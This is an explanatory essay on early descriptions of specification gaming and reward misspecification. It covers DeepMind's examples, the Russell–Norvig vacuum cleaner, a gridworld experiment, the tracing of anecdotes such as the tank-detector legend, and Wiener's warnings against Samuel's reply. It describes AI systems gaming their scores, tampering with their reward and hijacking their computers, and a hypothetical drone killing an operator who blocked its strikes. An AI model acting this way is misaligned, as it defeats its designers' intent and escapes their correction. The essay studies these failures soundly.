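# Early descriptions of specification gaming and reward misspecification, and how to judge foresight

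## What specification gaming is, and what it would mean to have foreseen it

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal goal a machine's designers gave it without achieving what they intended. Many researchers call it reward hacking. This definition closely follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, who had collected about 60 examples by then. In one example, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the blocks, which is fairly hard, the arm flipped the red one over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

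People described machines of this sort decades before anyone trained a robot arm in this way. Some had seen the behavior in their own programs, others warned of it, and a few argued that it had to happen. We need to define a few terms before asking whether any of them foresaw the later cases.

An optimiser is any procedure that searches among possible behaviours or designs for one with a high score. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more frequent. An evolutionary algorithm scores each member of a population of candidate designs using a fitness function, lets the high scorers reproduce with small random changes, and repeats. In both cases, the designer specifies how the score is calculated.

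That score rarely measures the very thing the designer cares about, which may be expensive or impossible to measure. It measures a proxy, a quantity that the machine optimises in place of the intended goal, as the height of a block's bottom face stood in for a finished stack. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the score and what the designer wants. It is a fault in the score, whereas specification gaming is something a machine does, and a faulty score can sit in a program for years without any gaming if the optimiser is too weak to find the loophole. Krakovna and colleagues point out an awkward consequence. A very good algorithm may turn a slight misspecification into an intricate solution quite unlike the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would have stayed closer to the designer's wishes. Getting the score right can therefore matter more as algorithms improve. (Economists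 have a relative of this idea in Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

A machine might also raise its reward by interfering with whatever produces or measures it, for instance by overwriting the reward value in the computer's memory. This is called reward tampering, or wireheading in older texts.

Surprising behaviour is not always gaming. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, played a move in their match that astonished experts, and everyone counts that move as a success. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped block and acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The difference lies in the designer's intention, so anyone who says that an old program gamed its score has to show what its designer wanted as well as what the program did.

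### The vacuum cleaner

The best-known early example is hypothetical and involves no learning. In the third edition (2010) of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's university textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the chapter *Intelligent Agents* introduces a robot vacuum cleaner and a plausible way to score it, by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The chapter defines a rational agent as one that selects whatever action it expects to maximise its score, given what it has perceived and what it knows. A rational cleaner can therefore maximise its score by sucking up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and sucking it up again, repeatedly, until the shift ends.

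Russell and Norvig give no figures for this, so the ones here are illustrative. A room has ten squares with one unit of dirt on each. For simplicity, a cleaner can clear the whole room in one step and empty its whole bag in another. Over six steps, one cleaner clears the room and then stands still, while another collects all the dirt and dumps it back out three times. The textbook's remedy is to award a point for each clean square at each step, and the second-to-last column scores both cleaners this way.

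| Behaviour over six steps | Score for dirt sucked up | Score for clean squares | Floor at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then stop | 10 | 60 | clean |
| Suck and dump, three times | 30 | 30 | dirty |

The ranking reverses between the two columns, although the room and the machine's abilities are the same in both. The chapter therefore generally advises writing the measure in terms of what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent ought to behave.

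Whether the loophole exists depends on small details. In the two-square world that the chapter goes on to analyse, the cleaner can only move left, move right and suck, so it cannot dump dirt. *The Vacuum World*, a Lisp program on a University of Washington course site, computes the score by counting the pieces of dirt inside the cleaner's body. Dumping dirt therefore lowers the score, and sucking it up again only restores it. But the program's comment describes a score of 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, so somebody who read only the comment would wrongly predict that the cleaner could gain points by dumping dirt and sucking it up again.

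Which edition of the textbook first has the example depends on what counts as the example. *Intelligent Agents*, the same chapter in the first edition (Russell and Norvig, 1995), already has the essential point in a footnote. It says that if success is measured by the dirt cleaned up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. This agent brings in dirt from outside rather than dumping dirt it has already collected, and the floor presumably ends up clean after a morning of pointless work. The footnote adds that someone might choose such a poor measure because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is.

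The dumping version was in print by 2010 at the latest. It may be older, since Russell and Norvig state in the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence* that they had significantly rewritten every chapter since 1995, and that edition's contents list gives performance measures their own heading. The loophole itself can safely be dated to 1995. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a paper on robots that treat their stated reward as imperfect evidence of the intended one, describes the cleaner that ejects dust to collect more of it as a case of reward hacking and cites the 2010 edition. A reader who relied on that citation alone would date the loophole fifteen years too late.

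These cleaners are all imaginary, but Osei (2026) trained a simulated one in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The grid has 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin, and the agent can either carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, up to a maximum of 24, while the intended score counts loads that reach the bin. Osei trained an agent for 500 episodes on the sensor's count, with a small added signal to guide it around the grid. The trained agent covered two patches of dirt, scoring 23 on the sensor and 0 on the intended measure. Osei also wrote an honest policy and a cheating one by hand and ran both on 20 random layouts. Their average sensor scores were nearly the same, 23.9 for the honest policy and 24.0 for the cheating one, although the honest policy delivered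 3.6 loads on average and the cheating one delivered none.

This is decent evidence that an ordinary learning program will take the kind of loophole the textbook describes when one is available, but it is weaker than the scores suggest. Osei built the loophole on purpose and trained the agent on a single layout. Covering dirt takes one action, while delivery takes a long chain of them, so the agent may not have come across delivery often enough to learn it. Her figures also disagree slightly. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells, so a reading of 23 means three cells changed, but her tally for the same run lists two.

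### Where "before deep learning" ends

The period runs to the end of 2012. Any single cutoff date is a convention, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is older than that as a technique. But in the autumn of 2012 a deep network won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field changed direction. The cases that people now cite as confirmation came later, so nobody writing in 2012 or earlier could have known about them. In 2016 two researchers described an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly over the same reward-bearing blocks and never finished the course. The flipped block dates from 2017.

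The years 2013 and 2014 are borderline. Researchers had begun combining deep networks with reinforcement learning, and in late 2013 DeepMind showed a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen, but the famous failures had not yet appeared. A passage from those two years may still show foresight, but it needs separate treatment because its author could already see what kind of machines were coming.

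Authors who wrote before the cut-off may still have known of some examples, since older programs had also exploited their scores. The general idea is ancient. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* names the problem after him and cites a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

### Reports, warnings, arguments and forecasts

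Most old passages about badly chosen goals are not predictions, though people tend to group them together as if they were. It helps to sort them by what would prove the author wrong.

A report is a claim that somebody observed a failure in a real system, as in the account of the flipped block. It can be false, if the programmer misremembered or the story was exaggerated in retelling, but it concerns the past, so its author earns credit for noticing rather than for foreseeing. Reports still matter for judging foresight, because once several were in circulation, predicting that the same thing would happen again took less insight.

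A warning states that a failure may happen, without giving a probability or date. No later event can contradict it, so it is weak evidence of foresight. If no learning program had ever gamed its score, a warning that one might would still look like sensible advice. Even so, a warning deserves a little credit if it pointed to something specific that hardly anyone else was considering. The 1995 footnote is probably a warning of this kind, although Russell and Norvig write that the clever agent is "bound to" bring in its load of dirt, which is a stronger claim if taken literally. The same page also describes a measure that gives top marks to a cleaner that finds time to go windsurfing, which suggests that the passage is advice to designers rather than a prediction.

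An argument derives the failure from stated premises. Russell (2014) gave a short one in *Of myths and moonshine* in November of that year, inside the borderline period. Suppose a system optimises a function of n variables, but the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. The system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the solution may be highly undesirable. This happens because changing a variable outside the objective does not itself lower the score. If changing it increases something inside the objective even slightly, the optimiser keeps changing it until it reaches some limit. In the vacuum cleaner's case, the score does not count dumped dirt, and dumping provides more dirt to suck up, so the machine dumps as often as the shift allows.

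We can check an argument of this kind on paper, and it may be sound even if nobody ever builds a machine that fits it. Soundness alone is therefore not enough to earn credit for foresight. The premises must also describe machines that people were going to build, and the conclusion must be definite enough that those machines' behavior could have contradicted it. Russell's "often" makes this harder to settle.

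A forecast states that something will happen under stated conditions. It can turn out false, so its author deserves some credit if it comes true. Krakovna and colleagues end their post with a modest forecast that specification problems are likely to become more challenging as AI systems get better at satisfying the literal terms of a task. This could have proved false if systems had improved while the problems shrank. Their remark in the same post that a very good algorithm "might" find an intricate unintended solution is a warning, not a forecast. The forecast would be easier to judge if it gave a date or some measure of "more challenging".

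### What hangs on the judgement

Whether an author foresaw specification gaming matters partly because authors rarely make only one claim. Krakovna and colleagues go from the flipped block to a very advanced system that hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. Suppose an author was right about the blocks long in advance. Whether that is a reason to trust the same author about the computer depends on whether both claims rest on the same reasoning, and on how hard it was to be right about the blocks. If anyone who knew the story of Midas would have made the same prediction, being right is little evidence of the author's good judgement.

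The other reason is that warnings are easy to produce, and people are now issuing far too many to act on. It would be useful to know what the old warnings that came true had in common, and how they differed from those that came to nothing. A warning's originality is a poor guide to its usefulness. A designer can know that scores have loopholes without knowing where the loophole in a particular score is. More than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook by the time the second appeared, yet the Lego reward still went wrong 22 years after the textbook's footnote about the cleaner.

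The assessment has seven steps. The first is to find the earliest text and check that its story is true. The second is to write a claim sheet, a record of what the passage asserts, before comparing it with later events. The third is to estimate the background expectation, which is how likely an informed person of the time would have judged the claim to be without the author's help. The fourth is to record what happened after 2012. The fifth is to match the claim to that record while guarding against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it. The sixth is to count the failures in the reference set, which is all the comparable claims, right and wrong, from which somebody picked the successful one. The seventh is to weigh the result with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed success if the author had real insight, divided by its probability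 if the author had none.

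## Finding the first text and checking that the story is true

An old account of a misbehaving machine may describe a failure that never happened, or it may have been written long after the date its admirers give. A reader can check for both problems by following citations back from any available version and noting whether each writer saw the failure or heard about it from someone else. The search ends with a person who ran the experiment or a writer who cites nobody. Earlier editions of the same book are also worth checking, which is how the date of the vacuum cleaner's loophole moved from 2010 back to 1995.

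True stories can usually be traced to a source, even when they have been badly distorted. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen's essay on the most famous story of this kind, gives an example. People in AI like to say that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected a single graduate student to solve computer vision in one summer. The source is a 1955 proposal, which says that ten carefully chosen scientists working for two months could make a significant advance on one or more problems. The popular version is wrong, but anyone who reads the proposal can see where it came from.

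### Grading the evidence

The best evidence is a paper in which the experimenters describe the failure soon after it happened. Randløv and Alstrøm published one in 1998 about a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle and rode in circles. Two later lists differ on whether it circled its starting point or its goal, and a reader can settle this by reading the paper.

A first-hand account from years later is weaker, because memories become neater over time. In a 2011 video, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky recalled a friend in Italy who had trained a machine to tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that the two sets had different notes in one bottom corner of the page. His friend checked and agreed that the machine had been using them. Minsky was there and his story is specific, but within a few sentences he changes the corner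 from left to right.

The next kind of evidence is personal communication. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate. *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, an early list of such cases, gives the source as a personal communication to Stuart Russell, while Branwen cites a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. The reader is relying on a secondhand report of what the programmers said.

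Retellings, in which nobody claims to have been present, are the weakest evidence. A hundred retellings are no better evidence than one if they all go back to the same person, and they can become inaccurate quickly. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to see whether people would spot the fault. Branwen found a 2017 article whose author presented the same classifier as a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident, even though the original paper was easy to find.

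Good evidence that an event happened does not establish what caused it. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* includes an entry on the space game *Elite Dangerous*, in which computer-controlled ships appeared with devastating weapons that no designer had made. A reader who looked into it found a forum post in which one of the game's programmers explained that a networking bug in his code was the cause. The ships really did have the weapons, but there was no sign that any program had learned to exploit the bug, so the case does not belong on a list of specification gaming.

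### The tank detector that learned the weather

In the usual version of the story, researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal weights to fit examples, to find tanks hidden among trees. It sorted the training photographs correctly and did just as well on photographs that the researchers had held back. But when the Pentagon tried it on new pictures, it did no better than chance. Somebody then noticed that the photographer had taken all the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and all the pictures without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

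Branwen and several others looked for a primary source for more than five years without finding one. He then collected every version he could and arranged them by decade. Almost every detail that could vary does:

- Tellers place the event in the 1960s, in the 1980s or in the 1991 Gulf War.
- The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood.
- In a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the tanks have the sunshine and the empty woods have the clouds. In Neil Fraser's version of 1998 it is the other way round.
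- Minsky, in the same video as the Bach story, blames the film, which somebody had developed differently for the two sets.
- The researchers discover their mistake within hours, or after further tests, or during a demonstration for the military. In a 2002 lecture at Rice University they discover it when unmanned tanks start firing wildly on overcast days.

Contradictions alone do not prove that a story is false, since people garble true stories too. The lack of a traceable source is a bigger problem. When tellers cite anything, they cite somebody recent, often Dreyfus, and the citations go back no further. In his video, Minsky tells a traceable story and an untraceable one within a couple of minutes. He says who trained the music machine and how he himself found the flaw, but he attributes the tank detector only to "one of our research institutions", with no name or date.

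Dreyfus probably did more than anyone to establish the story in print. He and his brother introduced it as a "legend" in the 1992 article, but a book he published that year tells it in nearly the same words without "legend". The 1972 edition of that book does not include the story. A similar version appears in a BBC documentary series broadcast in November 1991. One of Branwen's readers remembers hearing the story from a lecturer in 1990, and another person says he heard it in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network, but these are recollections from decades later. The earliest version with a firm date is from 1991, although many tellers place the event itself about thirty years earlier.

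Laveen Kanal wrote in 1991 that he and his colleagues at Philco-Ford had worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1962–63. By his account, the method worked so well that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. He mentioned no failure, either in that account or in the 1964 paper he published with N. C. Randall. The project's documents also describe a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the pictures, which would have made it hard for the system to sort them by the weather.

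The other piece is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent in 2013 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had often used the tank story. Fredkin said that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he said, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network trained to detect tanks. He stood up afterwards and remarked that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone had checked whether this was true.

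Branwen suggests that Fredkin had heard a talk about Kanal's project, that people repeated his question because it was a good one and gradually came to tell it as a finding, and that nobody could correct the story because the reports were classified. This guess is reasonable and would explain why the story has an army and tanks in it, but the details match only loosely. Kanal's group used aerial photographs and calculated the weights by statistical methods, whereas Fredkin remembered pictures of a field and a "random net" that learned by training. Either man may have misremembered, or there may have been two projects.

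The tank story therefore should not count as a report. Nobody can rule out that some army's network once learned to detect the weather instead of tanks, but there is no good evidence that one did. Fredkin's remark would be impressive if he made it in the early 1960s, because he would have spotted this kind of flaw without first seeing the network fail. But the evidence for that date is his own recollection half a century later, when the story was already famous.

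Similar failures do happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and his classifier learned to tell the classes apart by the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich was describing his own project, so his account is much better evidence than the tank story. It is still not a clear case of specification gaming. Branwen points out that better data would fix a fault like this, but no amount of data would fix a reward that measures the wrong thing.

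### The cobras and the drone

Writers on bad incentives often cite the story of a cobra bounty in British India, in which people bred cobras to collect the money and released them when the government cancelled the bounty. A reader commenting on *Examples of AI's behaving badly* cited Wikipedia to point out that this story is poorly documented and that a similar one about rats in Hanoi has better support. There the French colonial government paid for rats' tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and let the animals go. A reader's comment based on Wikipedia is not strong evidence, but it is reason enough not to treat the cobra story as established, and the rat story illustrates the same point about incentives.

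In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes refused permission to strike, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. Newspapers around the world reported this as a test the Air Force had run. Within days Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference and published his remarks, that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

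The drone story is therefore a warning rather than a report, and it does not belong in a list of events after 2012 that confirmed the old warnings. Branwen suspects that the tank story also began as something a person supposed and was later retold as something a machine did. The drone story was easier to correct because its author was still around and reporters asked him about it within the week.

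### What the collections leave out

Most people now meet these cases in collections, so it matters how the collectors found them. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues gathered stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The people who submitted the chosen anecdotes became co-authors, so most of the anecdotes are first-hand accounts, though written after the events. This makes the collection far more reliable than hearsay.

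"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" is what its organisers call a "greatest hits" collection, so it doesn't show what evolutionary algorithms usually do. An anecdote was included only if someone who read the mailing lists remembered being surprised and wrote in, and the organisers then chose it. Not all 32 anecdotes are failures. Two of the four categories cover badly chosen fitness functions and exploited bugs, while the others cover solutions that were better than anyone expected and solutions that resembled living things. Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. They are well placed to judge, but the anecdotes can't be used to test this because nobody counted the runs that went as planned.

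In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) merged other people's lists into one, added a form for new submissions, and asked for behaviour that was clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. She thanks Branwen, the researcher Alex Irpan and others for examples. When a case appears in several lists, the collectors may therefore have copied it from one another.

The entries in such lists vary a lot in quality, so each needs its own grade, whatever one thinks of the collector. Branwen's list, on the same page as his history of the tank story, includes published papers alongside three anecdotes from Irpan, who says they are all second-hand. It also includes a story about a planning program for a Mars mission whose best plan was to kill two thirds of the crew, and the only source for that story is a username.

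Neither collection can include bugs that researchers fixed and never mentioned, which is probably the largest gap. When a program exploits a mistake, the researcher normally corrects it, runs the experiment again, and describes the corrected version in the published paper. Lehman and colleagues say that their field usually treats such results as obstacles to get past. The first recorded failure is therefore unlikely to be the first that occurred, and a decade with few recorded failures may only mean that people were fixing them without writing about them.

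### Dating a recollection

Suppose a researcher recalls in 2018 how a program failed in 1994. If we believe the researcher, the failure happened in 1994, but people may not have written about it until later. To show what people could have read in 1994, we need a text from that year.

Karl Sims, who evolved block-shaped creatures in a simulated world, is a good test case because he wrote about them in 1994 and co-authored the 2018 collection. In the 2018 account, some creatures that should have learned to walk instead grew tall and rigid and reached a high speed by falling over, and a few somersaulted. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a page about his video of the project, lists two technical papers from that year. In one of them, Sims writes that it "can be necessary" to stop creatures gaining speed "by simply falling over". He did this by letting each body settle before the test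 began.

So a 1994 paper describes the falling, which settles the date, but neither of Sims's papers from that year mentions the somersaults. Tall creatures appear only in the other paper, where Sims made them start further back in a contest for a cube so that they could not win by falling onto it. The phrase "can be necessary" does not establish that the falling happened, although Sims would have had little reason to invent the precaution. We need the 2018 account to be sure of the event.

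Another of Sims's cases fails the same test. In the 2018 account, swimming creatures twitched small body parts to exploit errors in a crude method of calculating motion. The 1994 paper describes a more accurate method and never mentions the crude one or the twitching. Sims had presumably fixed the problem before he wrote the paper, and so left it out. He deserves credit for his general statement in 1994 that evolving creatures will "inevitably" find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, but the evidence for the twitching swimmers dates from 2018.

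An earlier description could still turn up. Sims mentions a 1994 television programme with additional footage. He also mentions a set of "bloopers" in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat, but he doesn't date them. If the programme shows the swimmers and explains what they are doing, the earliest known description moves back 24 years, to 1994.

Colleagues may also have known about the swimmers long before 2018. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers mostly shared such stories by word of mouth, within their own groups and as comic relief in conference talks. So if someone wrote in 2000 that optimisers exploit bugs, and we find no earlier text, we still can't tell whether they worked it out alone or heard about it at a conference.

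## Norbert Wiener's warnings and Arthur Samuel's reply, 1949–1964

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. From 1949 until his death in 1964, he warned about machines that learn. The danger he described changed from one text to the next, and only some concern specification gaming.

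### The early versions

In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of the *New York Times*, invited Wiener to describe what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. According to Beyond THC, Markel was dissatisfied with Wiener's draft. The newspaper printed none of it for about six decades. In the extracts that Vice reproduced, Wiener writes that every degree of independence we give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He compares such machines to a genie that will not willingly return to its bottle and may not be well disposed to us.

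The draft is a warning about disobedience. It is not an early description of specification gaming, because a machine that games its score is carrying out its instructions. It also cannot have influenced what people expected in the 1950s, since the public could not read it.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener presented cybernetics to general readers. In the revised edition, he counts the chess-playing machine among devices with "very sinister possibilities" because Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had suggested that it might be a first step towards a machine for evaluating military situations. Wiener also quotes Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had imagined a machine that could govern a state or even the whole planet. Wiener thought Dubarle's machine was far too crude to take control of anyone by itself, but he worried that some people would use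 it to control everyone else.

One remark in the same chapter is closer to specification gaming. Wiener distinguishes a learning machine's fixed features, which he calls constraints, from its preferences, which learning can change. He warns that if the builder does not make the rules of chess constraints, the machine may turn "without notice" into one that does a totally different task. But he does not mention any score that the new task would satisfy, so the warning is about a machine drifting away from its job rather than exploiting the job's definition.

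These passages cannot safely be dated to 1950 unless they are found in the first edition. Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint of the revised text, writes that Wiener reorganised the book and that some of its blunter comments disappeared, although several chapters stayed essentially the same.

In a 1952 paper on the future of automatic machinery, Wiener called the danger "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and denied that it lay in any independent will or purpose of the machine. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program gave Wiener his best evidence, became Wiener's best-known critic. Samuel (1981) quotes this description in his draft comments on the paper.

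### The argument of 1960

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), adapted from a lecture the previous December, appeared in *Science* on 6 May. Wiener begins by rejecting a view he attributes to the man in the street, that a machine cannot be original because nothing can come out of it that has not been put into it. He also rejects the conclusion people draw from this, that a machine must always remain under our control and that we can step in whenever we like.

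His evidence is the checkers program. It scored each legal move by weighting such factors as the number of pieces and their mobility, and played the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing and reviewed the record of past games, looking for the weights that best matched the games won rather than lost or drawn. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it. The list of factors was fixed, but the detailed weighting and the program's tactics could be quite unforeseen.

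Wiener then turns to speed. He grants that we may eventually understand any machine, but it may finish its task long before we understand it. He gives the example of a driver who notices an obstacle too late to react before the car hits the wall.

Being able to stop the machine does not solve this. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles but cannot stand because he does not feel his body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know when to use it.

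Towards the end of the article, Wiener warns in general terms that we should expect unsatisfactory results when people and a machine work towards a common purpose that the people have communicated incompletely. If we also cannot interfere in time, he writes, we had better make sure that the purpose we put into the machine is what we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The machine does the wrong thing because its purpose is incomplete. Nobody prevents this, because designers cannot rule out a bad strategy they do not foresee, and they cannot correct it in time if the machine acts too fast. The vacuum cleaner that sucks up dirt and dumps it again has a badly flawed score, but an owner who was watching would switch it off after the first dump. Wiener's argument would apply fully only to a cleaner that finished running before anyone could look.

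Wiener's main application is a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change too quickly anyway. Its programmers would have to use a war game with rules for victory. If those rules do not match what the country wants, Wiener thinks it "more than likely" that the machine may find a policy that wins on points and sacrifices everything else, even national survival, which would be specification gaming in the full sense.

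He also imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The score is misspecified, since the owner asked for output when he wanted profit. But the factory does not need to learn anything or discover a strategy, and six months is enough time for a person to follow what is happening. The example better supports Wiener's point about information, because the owner could have stopped the machines on any day but did not know that he should.

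Wiener made this argument in his 1960 article, but he may have made it earlier. The first place to look for an earlier version is the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

### The harder claim of 1964

Wiener returned to the war machine in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book based partly on lectures from 1962. He retells the folk tales about wishes granted too literally that he had used in *Science*, but states the claim more firmly. He writes that a machine set to play for victory will not give "the slightest attention" to anything except victory according to the rules. In a war game it will pursue that goal whatever the consequences, including the extermination of its own side, unless the definition of victory explicitly includes survival.

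In 1960 Wiener wrote that a bad result was "more than likely" and that the machine "may" produce it. In 1964 he wrote "will" and named the condition under which the claim no longer holds. The later version is more useful to a designer because it identifies what to change. Suppose one plan wins by 60 points and leaves the country intact, while another wins by 61 points and leaves no survivors. The machine chooses the second plan. If its programmers redefine victory so that a side with no survivors has lost, it chooses the first.

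If each surviving city earned points, the highest-scoring plan might well protect the cities, but Wiener's claim was that the machine would protect them only because they earned points. He was not claiming that every such machine would destroy its own side.

Wiener made the same point more plainly that February in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report. He said the criterion for winning must be "what you really want and not a formalization of what you want". Otherwise, one can build a computer that will "win the war technically and destroy everything". This is close to the distinction between a goal and a proxy.

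*God and Golem* also explains why we may fail to correct a bad goal. Wiener observes that people usually get what they want by checking each intermediate result against what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He writes that he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He considers failsafe devices only a partial answer, because an engineer can design a pump to fail by emptying itself rather than by exploding only if he already knows that it might explode.

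He adds that an inadequate view of human purposes had done relatively little harm because people lacked the technical means to act on it. Better engineering would remove this protection. Fifty-six years later, Krakovna and colleagues similarly wrote that getting the score right may matter more as algorithms improve.

When nobody can write a goal down as rules, Wiener preferred to have an expert teach the machine and criticise its work, at least at first. His example was machine translation, which could also be tested by having one machine translate a text from English into Danish and an independent machine translate it back, then comparing the result with the original. Wiener thought that a good translator must pass this test, but that passing would not prove a translator good. He was right, since two machines that left the text in English would also pass.

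### What Samuel replied

Samuel's refutation appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extract printed by Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he makes the following points:

- A machine is not a genie. It does not work by magic, and it has no will.
- Nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, except when it malfunctions, which is infrequent.
- Any intentions that it seems to have are those its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules that the programmer also specified.
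- It cannot act on any of these until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
- Anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

One of the several cuts in the extract removes the words "Wiener, to the contrary" from the sentence about nothing coming out. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the sentence with those words included. Samuel was therefore contradicting Wiener by name, using almost the same sentence that Wiener had rejected in May.

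That sentence could mean that everything a program does follows from its instructions and data, which is true of any program that is working properly. It could also mean that the programmer foresaw everything the program would do. Only the second meaning would reassure someone worried about unforeseen strategies, and Samuel's own program is evidence against it. He wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights, but he did not decide whether command of the board, mobility and number of pieces should end up in the ratio 10:3:2 or 9:4:4, to use Wiener's example.

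In *God and Golem*, Wiener considers the objection that the designer built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. He accepts this "in one sense", but argues that a designer who had foreseen all the machine's new habits should have beaten it easily. He points out that Samuel's checkers program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a long time. Wiener admits that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice.

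Wiener's inference does not quite follow. A programmer might know every rule in his program, including the final weights, and still lose to it because the machine calculates faster. But this does not vindicate Samuel. A programmer who cannot work out what his program will do before it acts has not foreseen its behavior, and it makes little difference whether the cause is learning or speed.

### Whether a machine needs a will

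Samuel's denial that machines have a will does not answer Wiener's worry that people specify something other than what they want. If anything, Samuel's own account explains how the war machine would cause a disaster. The programmer specifies an intention, which is to win on points. Following rules the programmer also specified, the machine derives the subsidiary intention of sacrificing its own side's cities, because this gains points. The cities are destroyed even though the machine has not malfunctioned and nothing has come out that was not put in.

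Arthur Samuel has a much better case against another part of the 1960 article, where Wiener takes seriously the writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and argues that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But a slave has interests of his own before anyone gives him an order. On Samuel's account, a machine has only the intentions its programmer gave it and whatever follows from them, so Wiener needed to prove that machines could have interests of their own, and he assumed it instead. The same objection applies to the ill-disposed genie of 1949. According to Freethink, press coverage of the time described Wiener as a new and better-educated Butler, which may help explain why Samuel concentrated on the question of will.

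The two men agreed on more than the exchange in *Science* suggests. When U.S. News & World Report asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, Wiener answered that they obviously would not "unless we create a setup by which they will". Samuel, who in 1981 was still complaining that people of Wiener's outlook blamed the computer for "man's failings", quoted the 1952 remark about our own stupidities and called its conclusion "still valid". Both men therefore held people responsible. The remaining dispute was whether people could state their purposes completely enough in advance, or notice their mistakes in time. Samuel's quoted remarks do not address either question.

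Samuel's checkers program showed that a machine could find strategies its maker had not foreseen, but not that it would find strategies that satisfy a goal's wording and defeat its purpose. Checkers could not show this, because the rules leave no doubt about who has won and winning is the whole purpose of playing. A program therefore cannot win by the rules and still defeat the purpose of the game. Wiener himself wrote that the criterion of success causes no problem in games but is hard to reduce to formal rules in many other activities.

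### What Wiener lacked

Wiener had no observed case of a machine doing what he feared. The closest example in his 1960 article is a weakness of the checkers program that he mentions in passing. The program was clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because it used the same strategy throughout the game. When few pieces remained, the main problem was to move into position, and the usual valuation of pieces was a less reliable guide. The score had become a worse measure of progress toward winning, which is a mild form of reward misspecification. Wiener treated this as a technical weakness, suggested a separate policy for the endgame, and did not connect it with the war machine.

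Wiener also did not explain why a machine's search would lead it to the harmful plan. A literal-minded machine gives no weight to national survival, but nothing would steer it towards destroying the country unless doing so gained points. His argument needed two more premises: that some plan gains points by sacrificing what people care about, and that the machine searches widely enough to find it. Russell's 2014 argument about variables that the objective leaves out partly supplies the first premise. A program that only adjusted the weights on a fixed list of factors was unlikely to discover much, so it probably would not have met the second.

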